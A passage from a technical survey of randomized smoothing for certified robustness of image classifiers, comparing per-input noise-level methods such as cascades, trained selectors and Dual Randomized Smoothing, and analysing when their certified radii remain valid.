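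Randomized smoothing produces x + σε instead, which is the same thing up to a scale factor. Dividing x_t by √a_t leaves noise with standard deviation √((1 − a_t)/a_t), and setting this equal to σ gives

a_t = 1/(1 + σ²).

To smooth at a given σ, the user finds the step t with this value of a_t, multiplies the noisy image by √a_t and runs the denoiser once. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, which doubles σ. Noise of 0.5 therefore becomes 1.0, and the matching step has a_t = 0.5. Changing σ requires only a different t, whereas a network trained with Gaussian augmentation was trained at one noise level and does not take the current level as an input.

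Strictly speaking, the base classifier now changes with σ, because the denoiser behaves differently at each step. The certificate at any one noise level still holds, since Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any f, and f is fixed when σ is fixed. But the sigma-radius curve no longer describes a single fixed network, because raising σ both adds noise and switches the denoiser to a setting trained for that amount of noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a base classifier of this kind and fine-tunes it to the noise levels that a second model predicts.

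The denoiser cannot restore detail that the noise has destroyed. At high σ, many different clean images could have produced the same noisy copy, and the denoised result may show something other than the original object. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning* (2024) calls such results hallucinated images. Training a classifier to give them the original label can harm the classifier, so the method applies its two fine-tuning losses only to non-hallucinated images. Because lost detail cannot be restored, some images will still need light noise, however many noise levels the denoiser can handle. The denoiser also adds computation, because each of the 100,000 noisy copies must pass through the diffusion model before classification.

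## What a per-input radius guarantees

Cohen and colleagues' theorem is about a classifier that uses the same σ everywhere. When a search chooses σ(x) for an image x, the theorem applies to the classifier that would smooth every input with that one value. Write g(x; σ) for the class that smoothing with noise level σ gives at x. The guarantee is then

g(x + δ; σ(x)) = g(x; σ(x)) for every δ shorter than R.

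If an attacker changes x to x′ = x + δ, a deployed system receives only x′, runs its search there and returns g(x′; σ(x′)), not the left-hand side. The theorem does not relate σ(x′) to σ(x), so the answer can change even though δ is shorter than R.

### Two points that disagree

The slab from the earlier examples, whose flat walls are 2 apart, is enough to produce such a change. Let x lie 0.1 outside one wall and x′ lie 0.7 inside the same wall, directly opposite, so that the two points are 0.8 apart. A search for the largest radius over σ from 0.12 to 2, with 100,000 samples at each σ, gives these results:

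| Point | Best σ | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.00 | outer class | 0.84 |
| x′ | 0.35 | inner class | 0.69 |

Both radii are correct for the σ beside them. At σ = 2, smoothing also gives the outer class at x′, as the theorem requires, but the radius is only 0.59, so the search picks σ = 0.35, which gives the inner class. An attacker can therefore change the system's answer by moving x by 0.8, which is within the certified radius of 0.84.

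Unlike the flawless search in this example, real searches make errors and are random, so two runs on the same image can end at different noise levels.

Súkeník and colleagues give a more extreme counterexample to the gradient ascent of Alfarra and colleagues. The classifier f assigns one class to a disc of radius 1 in the plane and another class to everything else. At a point 50 away from the centre, the radius keeps growing with σ, so a long enough search certifies a radius above 50. The centre lies within that radius, but a search there that starts from σ = 0.25 lowers σ and returns the disc's class. They concede that the case is extreme, but argue that a certificate fails whenever some point inside the radius gets a quite different σ. However, a different σ only removes the proof that the class stays the same, and the class may still not change.

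### The asymmetric reading

Chen and colleagues call the guarantee of Insta-RS "asymmetric". They claim that x and x + δ get the same class when σ(x) is used for both, but make no such claim when each gets its own σ. Likewise, if the system receives a perturbed image x′ and the clean original lies within the radius around x′, smoothing the original with σ(x′) would give the same class. They see "no obvious drawbacks" in this compared with standard smoothing.

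With a global σ, certified accuracy at radius r is a lower bound on accuracy under attacks of length less than r, apart from sampling error, because every image that counts as certified keeps its correct label under those attacks. A drawback of a per-input σ is that this bound no longer follows, because the image is certified using σ(x) while the attacked copy x′ is smoothed with σ(x′).

The certificate at x′ does not restore the guarantee. It concerns how the original input x would be classified at noise level σ(x′), which the attacker influenced and at which nobody has measured accuracy on x. In the slab example, the certificate does not even reach x, because its radius is 0.69 and x is 0.8 away from x′.

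Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) defend a similar guarantee in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*. Their method, UCAN, gives each pixel its own noise level, and in its most adaptive version a neural network generates these levels from the image. They describe noise that changes between x and x + δ as a potential "soundness pitfall" of earlier methods. To address this, they compute the noise parameters from the clean input and hold them fixed for every perturbed version of it. They argue that certification always concerns one specific clean input, so the noise may depend on that input too.

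UCAN's theorem is correct for the classifier with fixed noise. But a deployed system doesn't have the clean input, and UCAN's prediction procedure regenerates the noise parameters for whatever input it receives. The most adaptive version of UCAN therefore has the same asymmetric guarantee as Insta-RS. The two simpler versions avoid this problem because they use the same noise pattern for every image.

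Súkeník and colleagues say that the radii from such searches lack mathematical justification, and they call Insta-RS's results invalid. In *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks*, Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson agree that Insta-RS's radii are invalid for the classifier used at test time.

The two sides disagree mainly about what should count as a "certified radius", and less about the mathematics. The optimized number correctly describes f near x at one noise level, and it can help to compare base networks. It would also be a valid guarantee for a system in which someone trustworthy fixes σ before an attacker can modify the input. For a system that searches for σ again on every input, Súkeník and colleagues are right that the number is not a certified radius.

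Measuring how often an attacker could exploit the gap on real images would require a separate experiment that perturbs certified images within their radii, reruns the search on every perturbed copy and counts the changed labels.

### Stored regions

One repair makes the system remember its past answers. Alfarra and colleagues added such a memory to the published version of their method. For each input, the system stores the image, the predicted class and the certified ball around it. A new input first gets its own σ, class and radius R. The system then compares it with every stored input. If the new input is at distance D from a stored input with radius R₁, and their balls overlap, these rules apply:

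| Case | Class returned | Radius returned |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the same class | its own | R |
| Classes differ, new input inside the stored ball | the stored class | the smaller of R and R₁ − D |
| Classes differ, new input outside the stored ball | its own | D − R₁ |

After this step, no two stored balls with different classes overlap, and any later input inside a stored ball gets that ball's class. The certificate therefore holds for the system with its memory, but only for inputs that arrive later.

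In the slab example, the answers for x and x′ depend on which image arrives first. If x arrives first, the system stores the outer class with radius 0.84. When x′ arrives, it lies inside that ball, so it gets the outer class and a radius of 0.04, and the attack on x fails. If x′ arrives first, the system stores the inner class with radius 0.69. When x arrives, it still gets the outer class, but with radius 0.11 instead of 0.84.

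An attacked image will often arrive first, since an attacker has no reason to submit the clean version beforehand. No stored ball then protects the prediction. The memory can also make the system misclassify clean images. Suppose x′ is a clean image whose correct label is the inner class. An attacker submits x first, and the system stores the outer class with radius 0.84. When x′ arrives later, the system gives it the outer class, although the search alone would have classified it correctly.

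Wang and colleagues store regions in which σ is constant. Each certified ball must lie within one region, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies throughout the ball. This fits the theorem more closely than fixing the predicted class does, but Súkeník and colleagues point out that the regions still depend on the order of the inputs. *Cert-SSBD* (2025), a defence against backdoors, also adapts certification to sample-specific noise by storing regions and updating each sample's region as it goes.

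Storing more inputs also takes more memory and requires more comparisons for each new input. Súkeník and colleagues add that separate devices would need to share one memory, because otherwise an image certified on one phone could have an adversarial example on another. Restarting a face-recognition camera would erase its earlier guarantees.

Their most serious objection is that the radius formula would stop mattering, because the memory would enforce any stored radius. Someone could classify the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a small constant σ and store a radius of 4 for each. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that no regions would collide. Certified accuracy at radius 4 would then equal accuracy on unaltered images, which was 83% for Cohen and colleagues' network at σ = 0.12. With ordinary randomized smoothing, that network cannot certify any image even at radius 0.5.

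Alfarra and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that arbitrary radii would work badly, because large ones would force wrong labels on later images and small ones would certify little. But large radii force wrong labels only when regions with different classes overlap, and none did in their experiments. They attribute this mainly to the images being far apart relative to the radii. Their benchmarks therefore don't measure how much the memory would hurt performance in heavy use.

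### Letting σ vary slowly

The other repair needs no memory. If σ(x) is a fixed function that changes slowly, the system cannot use a very different σ at x′. Súkeník and colleagues require that

|log σ(x) − log σ(x′)| ≤ r · ‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of inputs. With r = 0.01, σ can change by about 1% per unit of distance. They then repeat Cohen and colleagues' argument with two different noise levels and find the classifier that is least favourable to the predicted class. It no longer has a flat boundary. The other class occupies a ball if σ(x′) is smaller than σ(x), and everything outside a ball if it is larger.

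In high dimensions, this worst case allows only tiny changes in σ. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, most noise vectors have lengths close to 27.7, and only one in a thousand is shorter than 26.6. The base classifier could therefore predict another class everywhere within 26.6 of the image and still have p_A = 0.999. Reducing σ by 5%, to 0.475, would make about 81% of noise vectors shorter than 26.6, so the smoothed classifier would switch to the other class on the same image.

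Súkeník and colleagues prove a general version. Let N be the number of pixel values and ρ = σ(x′)/σ(x), with ρ below 1. Nobody can certify x′ from x, however close they are, if

log ρ² + 1 − ρ² < 2 · log(1 − p_A)/N.

At p_A = 0.999, this excludes any ρ below 0.908 on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on ImageNet. Increases are similarly limited, to about 4.8% on CIFAR-10. These are the loosest limits, because the two noise levels must be even closer when x′ is some distance away.

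The search methods easily exceed these limits. Neighbouring candidates in Insta-RS differ by at least 3%, which is already too much for ImageNet, and by more than 5% at the lower noise levels. However, the limits apply only to proofs that use p_A alone. A trained network probably does not switch class at a certain distance from each image, so a proof that used more information about f might allow σ to vary more.

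For such a function, the certified radius at x is the largest R for which the worst-case probability of the predicted class stays above one half at both the lowest σ allowed at that distance, σ(x)·e^(−rR), and the highest, σ(x)·e^(rR). Súkeník and colleagues prove that this radius is never larger than the ordinary radius for the same σ(x) and p_A. Any gain must therefore come from a better σ(x) and must outweigh this loss.

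They tested one function, which sets σ according to the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images:

σ(x) = σ_b · exp(r · (average distance − m)).

Here σ_b is a base noise level and m is a constant, set to 5 for CIFAR-10. The idea is that isolated images tend to lie farther from the decision boundary. With r = 0.01, an image whose average distance is 15 gets a σ only 11% above the base level.

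On CIFAR-10, this function certified more images than a global σ at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by softening the abrupt drop at the sampling cap. It was generally worse at 0.50. Accuracy on unaltered images did not differ significantly over eight runs (85.2% against 85.1% at 0.12, and 78.0% against 79.2% at 0.25), and the spread of accuracy between classes hardly changed. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distances between images reflect their content poorly. They could not apply the method to ImageNet because the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

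A later result replaces the nearest-neighbour formula with a trained network. Bergstrom and colleagues require σ(x) to stay above a minimum σ_min and to have a bounded Lipschitz constant L_σ, which is the most that σ can change per unit of distance. Their radius is

R = σ_min/(1 + 2·L_σ·K) · ½ · (Φ⁻¹(g_A) − Φ⁻¹(g_B)),

where g_A and g_B are the two largest average scores. K depends on the number of pixel values and on the smallest score that the method allows. If L_σ is zero and σ is constant, this is the standard formula.

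The radius depends on the input dimension through K, which is roughly 20 for MNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, even an L_σ of about 0.012 would halve the radius. The formula also uses σ_min instead of σ(x), so raising σ for one image can increase its radius only by changing its scores.

Bergstrom and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST. They report that it is as accurate as light noise on clean images and as robust as a global σ of 1 at large radii. The result at large radii is hard to reconcile with their stated settings, because with σ_min = 0.65, L_σ = 0.5 and scores no smaller than 10⁻⁷, the formula cannot give a radius above about 0.15. Larger radii would require a far smaller L_σ, which would make σ almost constant.

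In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues instead certify the adaptive steps together with the prediction. They use tools from differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the input can affect a random output. Their steps work on noisy inputs, whereas the searches for σ start from the exact image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a second model to keep σ constant throughout the certified ball.

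### Separate samples for choosing and certifying

Even the narrow statement about σ(x) is valid only if σ was fixed before the noisy copies were drawn, because the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes this. If a search picks the σ at which the copies happened to agree most often, and then computes the bound from the same copies, the bound is too optimistic.

With the 24-level grid search described earlier, up to 240 of 10,000 test images on average could get an overstated radius, instead of 10.

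Drawing fresh copies for the final certification avoids this, no matter how many candidates the search tried or how noisy its estimates were. Súkeník and colleagues suspect, based on the text of Insta-RS, that it computes its final radii from raw averages without a confidence bound. If so, those radii would be unreliable even at a fixed σ.

The other remedy, dividing α by the number of certified noise levels, costs little for two levels, such as σ₀ and the result of a search: with 100,000 copies at each, the sampling cap falls from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. For many levels, it wastes samples. Suppose that the budget is 108,000 copies and there are 16 candidates:

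| Use of the 108,000 copies | Sampling cap | Radius when 99% of copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 500 per candidate to choose σ, then 100,000 fresh copies | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
| 6,750 per candidate, with α divided by 16 | 2.98σ | 2.16σ |

Dividing the budget equally spends fifteen sixteenths of it on noise levels that the user then rejects.

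## Predicting the noise level with a second model

The test-time searches choose σ separately for each image, and an attacker who changes the image can change the chosen σ. A trained model or a fixed sequence of tests can choose σ instead. If that choice is based on smoothed predictions, we can prove how far an attacker must move the image to change the system's answer.

### A trained noise selector

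Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, train a neural network, the selector, to output a noise level for each image. The base classifier stays fixed. For each training image, they smooth the classifier's softmax outputs over ten noisy copies at the selected σ and minimize

L = (1 − λ) · L_CE + λ · D_KL.

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is low when the smoothed classifier gives the correct class a high score. On its own it would favour light noise. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the selected noise and Gaussian noise at a target level σ_t:

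D_KL = d · [½(σ/σ_t)² − ½ − ln(σ/σ_t)],

where d is the number of pixel values. It is zero when σ equals σ_t and grows as σ moves away in either direction. Hase and colleagues set σ_t to twice the noise level used to train the base classifier.

The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy (near 0) and robustness (near 1). Hase and colleagues draw a new λ at random for every training batch and feed it to the selector, so a user can change λ at test time without retraining. Because the objective does not include the certified radius, the selector learns how much noise an image tolerates rather than which σ gives the largest radius.

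The two terms, as printed, differ greatly in size. On CIFAR-10, choosing half the target level gives a D_KL of about 980, while guessing at random among the ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3. Even λ = 0.1 would then keep every σ close to the target. The experiments use values of λ up to 0.9, so the code may have scaled the penalty down.

An attacker can also target the selector. To limit this, Hase and colleagues run the selector on many noisy copies of the image and use the median output, a technique called median smoothing. If the selector's noise has standard deviation σ_m and the attacker moves the image by less than D, the new median must lie between the Φ(−D/σ_m) and Φ(D/σ_m) percentiles of the outputs for the original image. For D = σ_m/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles.

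This gives a valid certificate even though σ may change. The system has to certify the same class at every σ between the two percentiles, and the radius is the smallest one found there, or D if D is smaller. Cohen and colleagues' theorem then applies at whatever σ the attacked image gets. Hase and colleagues tested only the two ends of the range and the median, so their reported radii are approximate. The approximation may be good for an image whose sigma-radius curve has a single peak, because the smallest radius is then always at one end of the range.

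The experiments used a small network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 noisy copies. Certified accuracy was higher than with a global σ, even the best one for each radius, as long as the attacker could not influence the selector. When the attacker could, it was close to the baselines at small radii and fell behind at larger ones. Restricting the selector to a narrow range, such as 0.16 to 0.24 for one network, reduced the loss in accuracy.

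Results against simulated attacks were more favourable. Accuracy dropped sharply when the attack exploited an unprotected selector, but with median smoothing the system was more accurate than one with a global σ on both clean and attacked images. Only the certified results rule out the possibility that a stronger attack could succeed where these failed.

### A cascade from heavy noise to light

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) chooses σ without training a selector. Its cascade first smooths the image at the largest noise level, σ = 1.00. If one class has a probability above 0.5, the cascade returns it. Otherwise it tries σ = 0.50 and then 0.25, and it abstains if no class exceeds 0.5 at any level. The base classifier is a denoised smoothing model, so one network can handle all three levels.

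For the answer to stay the same on an attacked image, the class must keep its majority at the level where the cascade stopped, and no heavier level may start returning a different class. If the cascade stops at σ_k with class A, the certified radius is therefore the smaller of

σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the minimum of σ_j · Φ⁻¹(1 − p_j(y)),

where the minimum runs over all heavier noise levels σ_j and all other classes y, and p_j(y) is the probability of class y at σ_j. Suppose an image is a cat with probability 0.95 at σ = 0.50, which alone would give a radius of 0.82. If "dog" had a probability of 0.45 at σ = 1.00, an attacker would need to move the image only 0.13 to risk a majority for "dog", so the certified radius is 0.13. If no wrong class had more than 0.20 there, the radius would stay at 0.82.

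The cascade can also stop too early. It accepts σ = 1.00 as soon as p_A exceeds one half, even if p_A is 0.51 and the radius is 0.03, and never checks whether a smaller σ would give a larger radius. In the slab example, the cascade returns a radius of 0.46, although σ = 0.25 would give 0.89.

Raising the threshold p₀ above 0.5 makes the cascade move on to lighter noise more often. But the class's probability then has to stay above p₀ under attack, which shortens the radius to σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)). On CIFAR-10, raising p₀ from 0.5 to 0.6 increased accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 83.9% but reduced certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%.

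The table gives Jeong and Shin's CIFAR-10 results with 10,000 noisy copies, after fine-tuning the denoiser.

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.3% | 75.1% | 52.6% | 79.6% |
| 0.5 | 61.9% | 53.3% | 36.7% | 40.5% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 32.5% | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 15.3% | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| ACR | 0.535 | 0.664 | 0.577 | 0.645 |

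The cascade keeps the large radii of σ = 1.00 because an image that stops at the heaviest level has no heavier level to limit its radius. It also recovers most of the accuracy on unaltered images. However, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 21 points lower than that of σ = 0.25, and its ACR is slightly below that of σ = 0.50. A cascade of only 0.25 and 0.50 reaches an ACR of 0.680, higher than that of any of the three global levels.

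A confident mistake at heavy noise ends the cascade before lighter noise can correct it. Before fine-tuning, smoothing at σ = 1.00 alone made confident errors on 7.6% of images and failed with low confidence on 43.8%. The cascade reduced the low-confidence failures to 5.0%, but the confident errors rose to 14.5% because the lighter noise levels also made some. One of Jeong and Shin's fine-tuning losses targets these confident errors. When two noisy copies of a training image get the same wrong label, the loss pushes their predictions apart, so that the smoothed classifier abstains and the cascade continues. Used alone, this loss lowered the confident errors to 11.4%.

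Sharing one denoiser also improves accuracy on unaltered images. Jeong and Shin's cascade labelled 80.5% of them correctly with a shared denoiser and no fine-tuning, compared with 70.7% when they built it from networks trained separately with Gaussian augmentation.

### A valid certificate for the largest radius

Jeong and Shin also describe a rule that avoids stopping too early. Like a grid search, it returns the class with the largest radius over a fixed list of levels. Their certificate for this rule is

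R = ½ · [σ* · Φ⁻¹(p*) − max of σ_i · Φ⁻¹(p_i(y))],

where σ* and p* belong to the winning class, and the maximum runs over all noise levels and all other classes. Each quantity of the form σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. An attacker can therefore lower the winner's score and raise a rival's by at most the length of the perturbation, and the winner stays ahead until the two changes together close the gap.

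This fixes the failure in the counterexample with one point on each side of the slab's wall. With exact probabilities and the same range of σ, the formula gives a radius of about 0.48 instead of 0.84 for the point outside the slab, and 0.04 instead of 0.69 for the point inside it. A search over a fixed list of noise levels can therefore have a proper guarantee without storing past inputs, but some radii become much smaller.

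Jeong and Shin found that this rule often certifies more than the cascade when the number of noisy copies is large. They preferred the cascade because the rule has to test every noise level for every image, and because comparing close scores with few copies leads to more abstentions. On average, the cascade took only about 1.5 times as long as using a single noise level.

### Certifying the choice of σ

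Another approach is to certify the model that makes the choice. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) did this in *Robust and Accurate* for a choice between a smoothed classifier and a more accurate ordinary network that offers no guarantee. Their selector measures how evenly the classifier spreads its scores over the classes, and they smooth the selector too. An image gets a certificate only if the selector provably keeps choosing the smoothed classifier, and the radius is the smaller of the selector's and the classifier's.

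On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, one setting sent 45% of images to the smoothed classifier. It gave 80.0% accuracy on unaltered images and certified 28.2% at radius 1.0, while the smoothed classifier alone gave 57.2% accuracy and certified 42.2%. Every certified image had the same noise level.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which Sun, Mao and Vechev posted in December 2025 and published at ICLR 2026, uses a smoothed selector to choose σ itself. Its main theorem concerns a locally constant σ:

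*Suppose σ(x) has the same value at every point within distance R_σ of x₀, and let R_c be the ordinary certified radius at x₀ for the noise level σ(x₀). Then g(x; σ(x)) = g(x₀; σ(x₀)) for every x closer to x₀ than min(R_σ, R_c).*

Because x is less than R_σ away from x₀, the system smooths both points with the same noise level. Because x is also less than R_c away, Cohen and colleagues' theorem, applied at that noise level, guarantees that both points get the same class. σ may vary in any way outside the ball.

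Sun, Mao and Vechev prove the theorem differently, using the fact that σ · Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and they have checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. They say this approach is how they avoid the tight limits that Súkeník and colleagues found for a varying σ. Judging by the shorter argument, though, they seem to avoid those limits because σ is locally constant, since the limits apply only when two points have different noise levels.

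Sun, Mao and Vechev obtain R_σ without storing regions by letting σ take only a few values, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Predicting σ is then a classification task with three classes. They train a noise predictor and smooth it with a fixed noise level σ_e, so the standard formula gives R_σ, the distance within which the predicted σ cannot change. They set σ_e to the largest candidate, 1.0, because a smaller value would lower the cap that sampling puts on R_σ.

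Both radii come from sampling, so either can be too large. If R_c fails with probability at most α and R_σ with probability at most β, the combined certificate fails with probability at most α + β, even if the two errors are correlated. The experiments use α = β = 0.0005, which barely reduces either radius.

### One image from start to finish

Suppose the system receives an image of a cat:

1. It adds noise with σ_e = 1.0 to make 10,000 copies, denoises them and runs the predictor on each. The predictor chooses σ = 0.5 for 8,600 copies and another level for the rest.
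2. The lower confidence bound for σ = 0.5 is 0.848, so R_σ = 1.0 · Φ⁻¹(0.848) = 1.03.
3. It makes 10,000 new copies of the original image with σ = 0.5, denoises them and runs the classifier. The label is "cat" for 9,700 of them.
4. The lower confidence bound for "cat" is 0.964, so R_c = 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.964) = 0.90.
5. It returns "cat" with a certified radius of min(1.03, 0.90) = 0.90.

If an attacker moves the image by 0.8, the predictor still chooses σ = 0.5 and the classifier still returns "cat". If only 7,500 copies had agreed on σ = 0.5 in the first step, R_σ and the final radius would both have been 0.63, even though the classifier was unchanged. A large final radius requires nearly all of the predictor's copies to agree. For a radius of 2.0, at least 97.7% must agree.

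### Training the predictor and the classifier

For each training image, Sun, Mao and Vechev estimate the certified radius at every candidate σ and use the σ with the largest radius as the label. They discard images that have no certificate at any σ. Each estimate uses only 100 noisy copies of the image, and using 1,000 or 10,000 barely changed the results.

Ordinary labels treat every wrong σ as equally bad. Soft labels instead give each candidate a weight based on its radius:

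y_i = exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j).

The earlier hypothetical input with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 gets the weights 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14. The one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gets 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, so the loss clearly favours the middle level only for the first input. Training also gives more weight to images whose best σ is rare, because otherwise the predictor could do well by always choosing a common one.

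The predictor must choose the right σ and make the same choice under heavy noise, so a consistency loss penalizes it for giving different outputs on noisy copies of the same image. The penalty is stronger for images with a large certified radius, because only these need a large R_σ.

Sun, Mao and Vechev then fine-tune the classifier with per-example training, adding noise to each training image at its predicted σ. On CIFAR-10 they then retrain the predictor once, because the new classifier has different sigma-radius curves. The whole procedure took 19.5 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they did not retrain the predictor, and the procedure took about 5,900 GPU-hours, of which 5,400 went into measuring radii for the labels.

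### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows certified accuracy with 10,000 noisy copies. The first four columns of results use the same off-the-shelf classifier. The last two use a fine-tuned denoiser for the cascade and a fine-tuned classifier for the dual method.

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Dual | Cascade, fine-tuned | Dual, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.61% | 73.49% | 47.98% | 68.34% | 76.51% | 70.53% |
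| 0.25 | 73.90% | 62.23% | 39.85% | 55.25% | 54.78% | 57.48% |
| 0.5 | 57.02% | 49.46% | 32.17% | 41.28% | 39.15% | 45.27% |
| 0.75 | 35.30% | 38.20% | 25.16% | 29.01% | 28.46% | 34.15% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 28.58% | 19.34% | 19.85% | 21.33% | 24.68% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 11.22% | 10.30% | 7.62% | 11.40% | 12.46% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 4.89% | 3.54% | 5.31% | 6.65% |

The fine-tuned dual method beats the cascade at every radius except 0. The abstract of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports the gain at radius 0.5 as 15.6%, which is relative; the absolute gain is 6.1 percentage points.

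The dual method compares much less favourably with a global σ. With the off-the-shelf classifier, some global σ certifies more images than the dual method at every radius in the table. The single level σ = 0.5 is better at every radius up to 1.5, by 5 to 9 points up to radius 1.0, so the advantage does not come only from choosing the best global σ separately for each radius. The dual method certifies more images than σ = 0.5 only at radii above that level's sampling cap, which is about 1.6 with 10,000 copies.

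With fine-tuning, the dual method certifies more images than any of the three global levels from radius 1.5 upwards, but those levels still use the classifier without fine-tuning. Jeong and Shin fine-tuned a different classifier for a global σ of 0.5 and certified 52.7% of images at radius 0.5 and 32.4% at radius 1.0. The fine-tuned dual method certified 45.3% and 24.7% at the same radii. This comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but it gives no sign that fine-tuning closes the gap at small and medium radii.

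The choice of classifier and denoiser also affects the comparison with the cascade. In Jeong and Shin's own experiments, the cascade certified 16.2% at radius 1.5 and 8.8% at radius 2.0, both more than the dual method certifies here.

### Results on ImageNet, and the cost

On ImageNet, the candidates are σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0.

| Radius | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | Dual | Cascade, fine-tuned | Dual, fine-tuned |
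|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 67.8% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 54.6% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24.0% | 15.6% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

The fine-tuned dual method again beats the cascade at medium radii, by 2.8 to 7 points. At radius 2.0 it certifies only 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for the cascade. An image that the cascade accepts at σ = 1.0 keeps its full radius, while the dual method also requires that the predictor's choice be guaranteed to stay the same within a distance of 2.0.

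Even after fine-tuning, the dual method is below the better of the two off-the-shelf global levels at every radius in this table. Some of the differences, such as 74.0% against 74.4%, are too small to be meaningful, but the 7-point gap at radius 2.0 is meaningful.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.58 seconds on average with the dual method, 20.21 with the cascade and 14.07 with standard smoothing. The dual method adds only 60% to the standard time, even though it processes twice as many noisy copies, because the predictor is smaller than the classifier. Its time is the same for every image, whereas the cascade takes 14, 28 or 42 seconds depending on where it stops. (*RRISE* goes further and replaces the sampling with one pass through a trained network, but only for one fixed σ.)

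### Where the radius is lost

A perfect predictor would always choose the σ that gives the correct class its largest radius, and R_σ would never be the smaller of the two radii. The dual method would then certify at least as many images as the best global σ at every radius. With the off-the-shelf classifier on CIFAR-10, the dual method's certified accuracy is lower than it would be with a perfect predictor by at least 18 percentage points at radius 0, 16 at radius 0.5 and 9 at radius 1.0.

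At radius 0, a small R_σ does no harm as long as it is positive. The 18 points must come from images for which the predictor chose a σ that gives the wrong class or no answer, or for which no candidate σ produced a clear majority.

At larger radii, a small R_σ matters too. Sun, Mao and Vechev plot both kinds of loss but do not give totals. Another of their experiments allows a rough estimate. Its two candidates, σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.625, are so close that a wrong choice should change R_c very little. Interpolating between the global results for 0.5 and 1.0 suggests that using σ = 0.625 for every image would certify about 45% of images at radius 0.5 and 26% at radius 1.0, and σ = 0.5 does better. The dual method certified 42.9% and 23.5%. A small R_σ therefore probably lowered certified accuracy by at least two or three percentage points at these radii, and perhaps by five or more if most images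 got σ = 0.5.

The plots also show that reducing one loss can increase the other. Soft labels make the predictor choose the best σ less often, but fewer images lose a large part of their radius, and certified accuracy improves at nearly every radius. The consistency loss again makes the choices less accurate, but R_σ limits far fewer images. Overall, certified accuracy rises at large radii and falls slightly at small ones.

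More candidate noise levels make the predictor's task harder. Adding σ = 0.75 to the original three lowered certified accuracy at every radius. With only 0.25 and 0.5, the dual method labelled 78.4% of unaltered images correctly, five points more than a global σ of 0.5. Its certified accuracy stayed within three points of the global model's at all radii up to 1.5, but it could not certify any images at 1.75 or above.

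A larger predictor or more training data would probably not help much. Networks with 20 and 56 layers did about as well as the one with 110, and training on a fifth of the images worked nearly as well as training on all of them. The task itself may be hard. The predictor's input is always copies with noise of 1.0, even when the image needs noise of 0.25, and near the border between two choices R_σ is close to zero however good the predictor is.

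### Routing between expert models

The theorem allows each σ to have its own expert network, because the choice of classifier is constant wherever the predicted σ is constant. The noise predictor then sends each image to an expert, along with the noise level at which that expert works best. The predictor's training labels come from comparing the experts' radii, with each expert measured only at its own σ.

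Sun, Mao and Vechev tried this with one expert for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. At the low noise level, they replaced the off-the-shelf model with a fine-tuned network, and at the high level with a network that Sun and colleagues had trained for large radii. This also improved the combined system. Someone who already has strong networks for different noise levels only needs to train the router. But the router cannot improve on the expert it selects, and the router's own radius still limits the certificate.

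(The name invites confusion. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, from 2024, describes an unrelated method that smooths images in a lower-dimensional space.)

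## How large the gains are and what they are measured against

For CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.50, Chen and colleagues raised the ACR by 14% by choosing σ for each image, and Kung and Chen raised it by 22%. Alfarra and colleagues report a 33% gain from gradient ascent with Gaussian augmentation, but when Kung and Chen ran the same ascent on their own σ = 0.50 network, the ACR rose by only 0.4%. The searches differ in quality, but the papers also use different baselines.

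### Four baselines

The easiest baseline to beat is the training σ, reused for every test image. A retuned global σ is harder to beat, because it is the single noise level, out of several tried, that gives the same network its best results on the whole test set. The envelope is harder still, because it takes the best result at each radius, which can come from a different network or σ each time. The last baseline is the best σ for each image, found by an exhaustive search that uses the correct label. Apart from sampling error, no search over the same noise levels with the same network can beat it.

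A made-up test set of five images shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a network trained at σ = 1.00 gives these certified radii, with 0 for a wrong label or no answer:

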